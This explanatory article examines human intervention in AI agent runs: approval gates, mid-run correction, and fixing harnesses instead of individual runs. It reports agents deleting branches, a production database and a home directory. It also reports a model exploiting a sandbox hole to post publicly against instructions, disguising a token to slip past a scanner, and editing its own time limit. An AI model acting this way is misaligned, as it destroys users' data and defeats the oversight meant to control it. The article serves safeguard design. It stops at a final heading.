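# Human Intervention During AI Agent Runs: When It Helps and When It Hides Flaws

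## What human intervention in an agent run is

Human intervention in an AI agent run is anything a person does, while an AI system works through a task, to permit, stop or redirect what it does next. The need for it arose with agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by choosing actions, such as running commands or clicking buttons, and reading the results. An agent's bad action takes effect directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. People who build and use agents therefore supervise them, some more closely than others, but they disagree about what intervention accomplishes. Some think it makes agents safe and useful enough to employ. Others suspect that it hides defects that ought to be fixed and wastes the independence that made the agent worth having.

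### Agents, harnesses and runs

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. A language model without tools can only produce text, but with them it works in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's own coding agent gathers context, takes an action, verifies the result, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. Each result feeds into the choice of the next action, so an early misreading can shape everything after it.

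The harness is everything around the model that shapes this loop, including tools, instructions, permissions, tests and checks. Claude Code, for example, is a harness with Claude as the model inside it. The harness provides access to files and the command line, asks for permission, loads saved notes and chains the actions together. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, the software consultant Kief Morris (2026) uses "harness" to mean the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer an agent's work. As Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a team testing "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together, so a poor result may come from either.

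A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction until the agent finishes or something stops it. It produces a transcript, the full record of messages, actions and results, and an outcome, the state of the world afterwards. The two may not match, for example when an agent writes at the end of the transcript that it booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an incident adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work in git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, and others are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of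 them, and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In this example, the model chose the commands, the harness executed them with the access it had, and the run lasted from the request to the deletion.

### Ways of stepping in

In the logged incident, the agent ran the delete command. If the run had paused after the agent wrote the command but before executing it, a person could still have changed the outcome in several ways.

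The simplest intervention is to approve or refuse a single action. The harness pauses the run at an approval gate, shows the pending command, and waits as long as necessary for an answer. Anthropic's developer documentation lists several possible answers, which are approving the command as written, approving an altered version, approving it and saving a rule so that matching commands skip the gate next time, refusing with a reason, refusing with a suggested alternative, and replacing the instruction. In the case of the branches, altering the command to affect only the user's own machine would fix the immediate problem. Saving a rule that approves every branch deletion would let the next mistaken deletion run without review.

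A person can also approve a plan before the agent proposes any delete command. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the files, writes a plan, and normally leaves the source files alone until the user accepts it. The user can also change the plan in a text editor. If the cleanup had begun this way, the plan might well have mentioned the server, and the user could have deleted that word. One approval then covers many actions, which saves attention, but the user is judging a description, and "Delete stale branches" looks harmless whichever branches it means. In the same menu used to accept the plan, the user chooses whether to approve each later edit by hand or leave those decisions to software.

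A person watching the run can interrupt or correct the agent without a gate. Pressing the Escape key in Claude Code cancels the running command, and the agent waits for a new instruction. To correct the agent without stopping it, the user types a message such as "only the local ones" while it works. The agent reads the message after the commands in progress have finished, before its next step. Both methods depend on timing. If the delete is already running, the agent reads the correction too late, and an interruption saves at most the branches that the server has not yet removed. The harness takes snapshots of files before the agent edits them and can restore those files, but it has no snapshots of anything on a remote system, such as a database, a deployment or a shared branch.

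The user can go further and take over the task, stopping the agent, deleting three local branches by hand, and then either handing the task back or keeping it. According to Anthropic, one reason people interrupt Claude Code is that they want to do the testing, deployment or committing themselves. The result may be exactly right even though the agent did not produce the last part of it.

Sometimes the agent starts the exchange by asking whether the user means only local branches or the server's as well. Claude Code has a tool for this that asks the user up to four multiple-choice questions and pauses the run until they answer. Answering would have taken the user a few seconds and prevented the incident. Whether the agent asks depends on the model recognising that the request has two readings, and also on the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode, in which software reviews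 actions in place of the user, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

Reviewing finished work does not count as intervention in the run, since the run is over. Such review is often enough for code changes. The agent submits a pull request, a proposal that colleagues inspect before they merge it, and the project loses nothing if they turn it down. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), research agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review by morning. Review after the run would come too late to save the branches.

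An automated permission check, software that allows or blocks actions a person used to approve, is not human intervention either. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a check the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

Developers choose how much room to leave for human intervention. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can deliberately set an agent's autonomy even when its capabilities and environment are fixed. Their five levels range from the user as operator to the user as observer. A team can require human approval for every step a very capable agent takes, or let a mediocre one run without supervision.

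### What the person may be making up for

Suppose the user refuses the delete command and types "local only." The branches survive, but the problem the user had to correct could have at least four causes, which need different repairs.

The instruction may have been unclear. "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify where the branches are or how old they must be. A new human colleague might have asked, or might have guessed wrong. Tests of agents can have the same fault. Anthropic describes an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for measuring agents. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the grading software checks one particular location, an agent can fail "through no fault of its own." Anthropic considers a test task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Two engineers judging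 the branch cleanup would probably disagree, because the instruction doesn't define "old."

The agent may have lacked tools or information. A branch's name seldom shows whether a colleague still works on it, and the agent may be unable to look up open pull requests or the team's conventions. Anthropic's post describes a mistake of this sort, in which the agent wrongly assumes a branch is its own. An agent can also lose information during a run. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, Claude Code summarizes it, and detailed instructions from the beginning may be lost. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep standing rules in a file.

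The agent's permissions were also too broad. It could delete branches on the shared server, though the job may not have needed access to that server. A harness rule forbidding such commands, or a protection setting on the server, would have blocked the mistaken command with an error message. Telling the agent in conversation to leave the server alone is weaker, because that instruction can also be lost when the conversation is compressed. Anthropic recommends the harness rule for a hard guarantee.

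Finally, the model may choose badly even when it has all the information it needs. If the user had written "local branches only" and the agent had still deleted the branches on the server, the fault would have been in the model's judgment, since the instruction was clear and no information was missing. Anthropic uses the term "overeager behaviour" for one form of this weakness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. In another case from the log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check.

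Missing tools or information, broad permissions and a weak model are defects of the system (the model and harness together). An unclear instruction is not a system defect, because the user who clarifies it mid-run is supplying something only the user knew.

However, a vague request and a model's failure to ask about it can contribute to the same incident, since a better model would have noticed the ambiguity and asked. Anthropic describes a misinterpreted instruction, attributes the deletion to an overeager model, and justifies blocking the command partly because the request was vague. These explanations can all be right. A rough test is to change one factor at a time and consider whether the deletion would still have happened. Any one of three changes would have prevented it: a clearer request, access confined to the user's own machine, or a model that asks before it takes irreversible steps.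 Human help during the run is not necessarily the easiest fix or the most lasting one.

### Two senses of masking

Masking is human help that hides a defect in the model or harness from anyone reading the results, or that removes the pressure to fix it. Either problem can occur without the other.

In a hypothetical set of ten clearly worded cleanup requests, the agent deletes the right branches on its own in six. In the other four, it tries to delete branches on the server, the user stops it, and the cleanup then goes as intended. A team that grades outcomes records ten successes out of ten. The unassisted success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes with no human help during the run, is six in ten, assuming that it would have gone through with the four server deletions. The defect is missing from the team's score, but anyone who counts refusals and corrections in the transcripts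 can still find it, so this kind of masking is fairly easy to undo.

Leaving the defect unrepaired is harder to correct. The team may know about the four near misses and change nothing because somebody catches them every time. Morris distinguishes a person in the loop, who fixes a result they dislike, from a person on the loop, who changes the harness that produced it. A user who types "local only" for the fifth time has fixed five runs but left the harness unchanged, and the next user, who clicks "approve," loses the branches. Better bookkeeping does not fix this by itself, and it isn't always necessary. An administrator who protects the server's branches for an unrelated reason removes the danger without having seen any numbers.

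So an intervention can both improve a run and hide a flaw. The refusal improved this run because the branches would have been lost if the agent had been left alone. The agent can still delete anything on the server, and whether the refusal hid that flaw depends on what the team knows and changes afterwards.

If the vague request was the only fault, the user's answer improved the run and hid no defect. If the user did want the server's branches deleted but refused because they were nervous, the intervention spoiled a run that would have succeeded. A refusal with a written reason may also be how the team discovers the flaw, if someone responsible for the harness later reads it.

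### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about where a person belongs in a run, and they have taken four positions. The first is that a person should approve consequential actions before they happen. Anthropic has made automated checks the default but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The second is that the agent should work while a person watches and corrects it when it strays, because oversight means, in Anthropic's words, "being in a position to intervene when it matters." The third, held by Morris and others who favour working on the loop, is that people should put their effort into the harness so that the same correction is never needed twice. The fourth is that the agent and its automated checks should decide when to call a person, and do so only for a question or risk they cannot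 settle.

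## The case for approval before consequential actions

People who favour approval gates seldom want one before every action. *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, from the software company Elastic, recommends a pause before steps such as deleting data, blocking a user or disconnecting a machine from the network, to put "human judgment where judgment matters most." *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, a help page for the to-do-list app Todoist, puts the reason more plainly: "so nothing destructive happens without your say-so." Three arguments support this position: some actions cannot be undone, the agent cannot always infer what the user has authorised, and somebody has to answer for the result.

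### Irreversibility, authorisation and accountability

Review after the run is enough when somebody can undo the damage, which is why Anthropic's auto mode lets edits inside the project folder through unchecked. It comes too late when the agent wipes a disk that has no backup. In its document on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic tells them to give weight to the difference between unrecoverable situations and those that are bad but recoverable. It also tells them to accept a somewhat worse expected outcome in return for less variance: "If in doubt, don't." That guidance concerns the model's own choices, but the same reasoning supports approval gates, which make many runs slightly slower and prevent some of the rare runs that end in disaster.

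The argument from authorisation is that a more capable model does not automatically know whether a user has authorised a deletion, because that is a fact about the user. In another incident from the same log as the branch deletion, a user wrote "cancel my job," meaning a task running on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic therefore has its automated check treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even so, in most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites shared history.

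Asking the user resolves that kind of doubt if the decision is the user's to make. If the job belongs to a colleague, the user's "yes" is no better than the agent's guess, and the gate should send the question to the colleague instead.

One argument for requiring approval is accountability, since software cannot pay compensation or lose its job. NDTV reported that when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a customer's database in July 2025, the agent generated an apology, but the chief executive offered the refund and promised an investigation. An approval records who made a decision and when. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises developers to make standing approvals auditable and revocable, which lets an organisation check what it has allowed and withdraw it.

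This is the weakest of the three arguments specifically for an approval gate, because people can be responsible for an agent's actions without approving any of them. For example, businesses that build products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. An approval gate can also make someone take the blame without giving them any control, as when an approver has ten seconds to decide and sees only half the command.

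### How an approval gate works

The web-hosting company Vercel explains the mechanism with an imaginary bicycle repair shop, where an agent books repairs through a software tool. The developer adds a rule to the tool that holds bookings totaling more than $150 for a person's approval and lets cheaper ones go straight through. The rule is in the tool's code, so it applies whatever the model writes in the conversation.

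A rule can also depend on the kind of action or how many items it affects. Todoist adds a confirmation step when an automation would archive, delete or update many items at once. Elastic also recommends asking a person when the software is unsure how to classify something. A price threshold is easy to enforce but crude, since a $149 booking for the wrong customer goes through without approval.

The harness then has to pause the run, saving the exact details of the pending action and the history the agent needs to continue. AWS describes one method, a callback, in which the workflow sends a token with the request, waits, and resumes when the token comes back with an answer. Conditions can change during the wait. For example, if a colleague creates a new branch, a command that deletes branches by pattern may match more of them than the approver saw. A well-designed gate would save the list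 of branches or check it again before executing the command.

In the repair shop, the person sees a prompt that names the services and the total. Todoist gives the example "Delete 12 completed tasks?" with the options Delete and Cancel. If the person approves, the harness runs the saved action and the agent continues from the result. If the person refuses, the harness skips the action, and the agent can try something else or stop.

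An approval gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. The repair shop books nothing until someone responds, so silence counts as a refusal until then. In an urgent case, the harness can page whoever is on call, but sometimes nobody is available. When Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the harness normally turns to the user, but in an unattended session Anthropic has it end the run. Waiting has drawbacks, but a gate that let an action proceed after a timeout would delay the action without requiring approval.

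Some approval gates let the approver save a rule that automatically approves matching commands. AWS advises limiting each rule to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource. For riskier operations, it advises either disallowing saved rules or requiring people to reconfirm them periodically. It advises against approving all future operations of one type, because such approvals "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations."

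### What the approver needs to see

In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison posted the command Claude Code had run when it deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (Willison, 2025). `rm -rf` deletes everything listed after it without asking for confirmation. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. An approver skimming the command could easily miss it, but would need no expertise to understand a prompt that reads "this will delete your home folder." A rule confining the agent to the project folder would have blocked the command without a prompt.

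The approver therefore needs to see what the action will do, with any shorthand expanded. A person shown only "run cleanup.py" would have to approve the script without knowing what it does. Anthropic gives its automated check a similar rule. The check evaluates the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and it treats a chain of commands as one action.

The agent's own explanation is less useful than it seems. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its automated check reads the run, because a model can generate persuasive rationalisations, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. When Anthropic left those messages and the tool outputs in, the check did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it also removed the user's messages, the check began blocking actions users had plainly asked for. A human approver may get more out of an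 explanation than the automated check did, but the results still suggest showing the user's original request next to the action and treating the agent's account as a claim to verify.

In Elastic's example, an agent investigates a failing checkout service before asking for approval. It returns the likely cause, the supporting evidence, its confidence, and whether the proposed fix is consistent with that evidence. This is far better than showing only a command, but the approver also needs access to the underlying logs because the same agent wrote the summary. For the branch cleanup, a good approval prompt would quote "clean up old branches," list the branches by name, show that they are on the shared server, and include who last worked on each one and whether another copy exists.

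### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent and posting about it. Drawing on those posts, Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to 18 July. The project was under a "code and action freeze," and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

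The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless describes the loss as permanent. Such mistakes are a reason to require approval based on the type of action rather than the agent's opinion of whether it can be reversed.

On this account, Lemkin had told the agent to get approval, but only an instruction in the conversation required it to do so. An article on the technology site HackerNoon calls for limits "enforced at the tool level, not the instruction level." An approval gate on destructive database commands would have let Lemkin refuse them, but narrower permissions would have prevented the harm without a gate, and nobody needed the agent to change live data during a freeze.

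Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and responded mostly by changing what the agent could access. Fortune lists the changes as automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking their code.

### OpenAI's unauthorised GitHub post

A year later, a model bypassed a permission limit that this time was in place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During an evaluation, the model found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were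 for entrants to submit them as a pull request on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, prevented it from posting to GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then posted the results.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record submissions cite it. Restoring a backup cannot undo a publication. OpenAI mentions no approval gate on the upload. The user had already ruled out publishing on GitHub, so they could easily have refused a prompt asking for approval. However, a gate helps only if the agent has no other route to the action, and a model that can break out of its sandbox may also get around a gate built into that sandbox. A sandbox without the hole would have prevented the post,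 and keeping every credential that can publish to GitHub out of the model's reach might have prevented it too.

Because of this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI then restored limited access.

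Another incident poses a more serious problem for gates. The model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program was running. OpenAI concludes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, and that a safeguard should also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A person approving commands one at a time could have allowed every step. A gate can still work if it requires approval for the outcome, here access to the private solutions, and the approver sees the earlier blocked attempt.

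The monitor also misses some misaligned actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out.

### Would a narrower permission be better?

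The obvious objection to approval gates is that an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, so no one needs to stop it. Access restrictions also work at all hours, while human reviewers get tired. Anthropic believes that cybersecurity incidents in its model evaluations would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, though it adds that secure infrastructure is only one of several layers a developer needs.

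The objection is right when the task never requires the forbidden action. Replit's agent had no reason to write to live data during the freeze, and no project cleanup requires deleting a home directory. Asking a person to approve such an action creates a chance that they will approve it by mistake.

Removing an agent's access fails where the same action is sometimes legitimate. Some customers do want $400 of work on a bicycle, and some users who ask an agent to delete old branches do mean the ones on the server. The agent needs access to do those jobs, but that access also lets it make mistakes. Anthropic notes that sandboxes need new configuration for each new capability, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Finer rules help up to a point. A team could let the agent delete only branches it created, but somebody would still have to decide about the others, and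 the answer depends on what the user wants this time.

Developers can also combine narrow access with approval. HackerNoon proposes giving agents credentials that don't allow destructive actions until someone explicitly upgrades them for a particular purpose. People then have fewer prompts to answer, and the remaining ones involve real choices. How well people answer them can be measured separately.

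### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though not approval gates as such. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

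They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This is a modest demand, because a person can know about automation bias and still approve the fortieth request without reading it. The article also sets no limit on how many decisions one overseer may face.

Only one provision resembles an approval gate. An organisation using remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this double check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

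None of this applies yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. A coding agent that tidies up branches would probably fall into neither group. A company whose agent does fall into one could probably comply without requiring approval before each consequential action, if a trained person watches the system and can stop it in time.

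## The case for correcting an agent while it works

An approval gate pauses the agent only where its developer expected trouble. A person watching the run can step in at any point, even when the agent is doing something harmless but useless, such as comparing prices for a product the user doesn't want. Supporters of such correction argue that nobody writes complete instructions and that people often know things about the task that the agent doesn't. They also think an error takes less work to fix at the third step than at the thirtieth.

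### Learning what you want by watching

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete web tasks with an agent they could pause, override and restart. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, for a total of 400 runs. Participants said they often left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent going against it.

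A longer instruction wouldn't necessarily have helped. Someone who has never thought about toothpaste brands can't name one in advance, and trying to foresee every choice on a shopping site could take as much work as doing the shopping. With an approval step before payment, the user would also see the brand, but only after the agent had searched, compared products and filled the basket.

In some clashes of this kind, the user had stated the requirement, such as shoes under $100 or the weather in Pittsburgh, and the agent ignored it. In those runs the user was making up for a weakness in the agent. Outright changes of mind seem to be uncommon among programmers. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason, changing the requirements mid-task accounted for only 5%. That may undercount people who discover a preference as they watch, since "use the other library"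 could be classified as either a new requirement or a correction.

### What the person knows

The largest group of interruptions in that sample, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. One example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case it mishandles at the end of the month.

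When a session ran into trouble, such as errors or a failed test, users whom Claude rated as experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. A verified success requires hard evidence, like passing tests or committed code. Novices also gave up more often. Of their troubled sessions, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, so an expert's choice of easier tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A user could earn a high rating because their corrections went well, so the ratings don't cleanly separate what users knew from how their sessions turned out.

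Some of this knowledge, such as a team's naming rules, could go into a file of standing instructions. But the accountant may remember the unusual month-end case only when a wrong total appears.

### The price of a late correction

Passi and Singh (2026) show in *The Oversight Fallacy* how an early mistake can spread. Their example comes from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well coding agents handle ordinary lab work. One task was to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk as "stance," when a leg is on the ground, or "swing," when it is in the air. The agent had to convert leg positions to speeds, smooth out the noise, apply a threshold, and keep only the periods when the fly was walking.

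The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves video labels between the two without adjusting for this, every label ends up one frame off. The program still runs without errors, and a graph of the results looks plausible. Someone who notices the mistake while the agent is combining the files may only have to change one line, but a week later they would also have to redo every average and figure that used the labels.

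*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of agents' work is wasted. It covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to log them. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the users' commits, the versions they saved to the project, and users deleted about 30% before committing. Earlier correction might have prevented some of this waste, but some was probably unavoidable, since a programmer may ask for code just to see whether an idea works.

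The same data seem to favour working together. Sessions in which the person and the agent both wrote code cost a median of $0.92 per 100 committed lines, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote nearly everything. But sharing the typing lowers this figure automatically, because lines typed by hand add nothing to the agent's bill. The security results don't have this problem. An automated scan found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per committed line when the agent wrote nearly everything as when the two shared the work, but people may hand over whole projects when they care less about security.

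### More trust and more interruptions

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

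Experienced users may trust the agent more without interrupting it less. Someone who approves each action rarely has to interrupt, because the harness pauses the agent for approval and the user can refuse. Once the user turns these prompts off, interrupting is the main way to object before the agent finishes. People can also trust an agent with routine steps without trusting it with the whole task, and may be happy to skip the prompts because they know they can press Escape.

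Rough arithmetic suggests that this switch isn't the whole explanation. Suppose experience changes only the share of sessions without approvals, which rises from 20% to 40%, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions and 21% when they don't (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). Such a large difference is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also watch more closely or attempt harder tasks. Anthropic mentions both possibilities and adds that approval was the default setting at the time, so some users may have switched simply because they preferred the other setting.

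Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, the service other companies use to build on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly counted a person as involved, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

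None of this shows that the interruptions helped, because the 9% rate doesn't measure their effect on the run. People tend to interrupt when a task is hard or already going badly, so comparing interrupted and uninterrupted sessions would also mislead. Some interruptions weren't corrections. Users made 17% of them because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common failures was a user interrupting and ending the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Those users may have stopped a hopeless run or been impatient.

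Anthropic's figures for its own staff are, if anything, evidence against intervention. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. A better model or harness could have caused both changes, or staff may have learned to intervene less often but at better moments. Experiments that compare similar runs with and without correction would better separate these explanations.

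Anthropic's data on full sessions also come from a single product used overwhelmingly for programming, where users can run the code to see if it works. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval.

The *SWE-chat* sessions offer a partial check from outside the company, though about 69% of them also come from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they waited for it to stop, then pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a failure report. Language models assigned these labels, and the users were early adopters. Still, most correction in these sessions seems to happen between turns, when the agent has paused but the user doesn't consider the task finished.

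### Horthy's argument against unread code

In *Why Software Factories Fail*, Dex Horthy (2026) gives a reason to think agents will need human judgment no matter how good the harness is. His company, HumanLayer, sells a workspace for planning and reviewing agents' work, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The argument starts with how AI companies train coding models. They give the model a problem, let it make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the model so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. Horthy illustrates the scoring with a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software problems. In a project called fastlane, a missing check for an empty value crashes the program. The evaluator gives the agent the code as it was before a human fixed it, and hides tests it will later use to score the result. When the agent is done, the evaluator undoes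 any changes to the test files, in case the agent disabled a test, and runs the old tests and the hidden ones. The agent scores one if every test passes and zero otherwise.

That score doesn't measure whether the next programmer can change the code safely. A model can earn full marks with needless error handling, or by forcing data from one type into another just to pass a test. Bad design causes problems months later, when a change in one place breaks something elsewhere, and by then it is very hard to trace the damage to a particular decision and adjust the score. Horthy concludes that "no amount of harness engineering" can solve a problem that lies in the training. He accepts that AI reviewers can raise the minimum quality, but thinks the same training limits what they can recognise.

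According to Horthy, HumanLayer stopped reading the code its agents wrote in July 2025. Eventually a fault appeared that the agent couldn't fix, even with careful prompting, research and attempts to reproduce it. While the site was down and customers were angry, somebody had to dig through code that nobody had read for three months. Horthy now thinks agents start to struggle with a codebase after three to six months.

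He also admits that he "cannot prove this" because no good benchmark measures whether a model keeps a codebase in good condition over time. His main evidence is one company's experience with mid-2025 models. He concedes that newer models are much better at one-off problems, but he believes their effect on the quality of a whole codebase has barely improved.

The argument also overlooks that models can learn about good design from other sources, such as the code and textbooks in their earlier training data. People regularly spot flaws in a finished draft that they would have made themselves, so an AI reviewer may help more than Horthy expects. He doubts it can help much because a model that knew what good code looked like would probably write it in the first place. His evidence better supports the weaker claim that current tests don't measure maintainability well enough for people to stop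 reading the code.

Horthy's remedy is to make the human decisions earlier. Before the agent writes a substantial feature, people agree on the behaviour they want, then on how the parts of the system fit together, then on the program's internal layout, down to which function calls which. They then divide the work into slices they can test one at a time. Small changes still go straight to the agent. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, which makes it feasible to read every line. Most of this human work happens before the agent starts or after it stops, but the checks between slices let a person correct the first slice before the agent builds the second on top of it.

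Horthy also cites *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), a report by Faros AI, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, bugs per developer were 54% higher, and pull requests merged without review were 31.3% higher.

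These are a vendor's correlations, and Faros reports only the measures that reached statistical significance. The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and Faros hasn't yet adjusted bugs or incidents for size. The largest figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%, so if the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%. The measures may come from different groups of companies.

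The figures also don't measure what happens when agents work without people, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. Faros AI calls tighter review "the wrong response" and recommends a harness with the organisation's standards and tests built in. Horthy also wants fewer bad changes to reach review, but he relies on people to prevent them.

### What a person needs in order to step in

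Watching an agent helps little if the person watching can't tell when it is going wrong. Passi and Singh argue that a person needs knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, real control over it, and enough time to act. The laboratory team they studied examined its runs afterwards, so the cases show what a person would have to notice during a run but don't show anyone successfully correcting one.

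In one task, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. When they reviewed the steps, they judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." Someone who didn't know the lab's method could have watched the whole run without noticing the mistake.

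Even an expert needs information that makes errors easy to spot. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. For the walking task, the lab's lead researcher has a much quicker check, a graph of the fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, he knows at a glance that something went wrong earlier. However, the graph won't reveal that every label is one frame off, because the lines still alternate.

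Human control also can't depend only on settings the agent can change. When Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Finally, the person has to act before later steps depend on the error. Agents often work faster than people can follow. Passi and Singh point out that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Few people can watch closely for hours in case an agent makes a single mistake. In the walking task, it would be more practical for the agent to stop after drawing the leg graph so the researcher can look at the graph before the agent assigns any labels.

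## The case for fixing the system instead of the run

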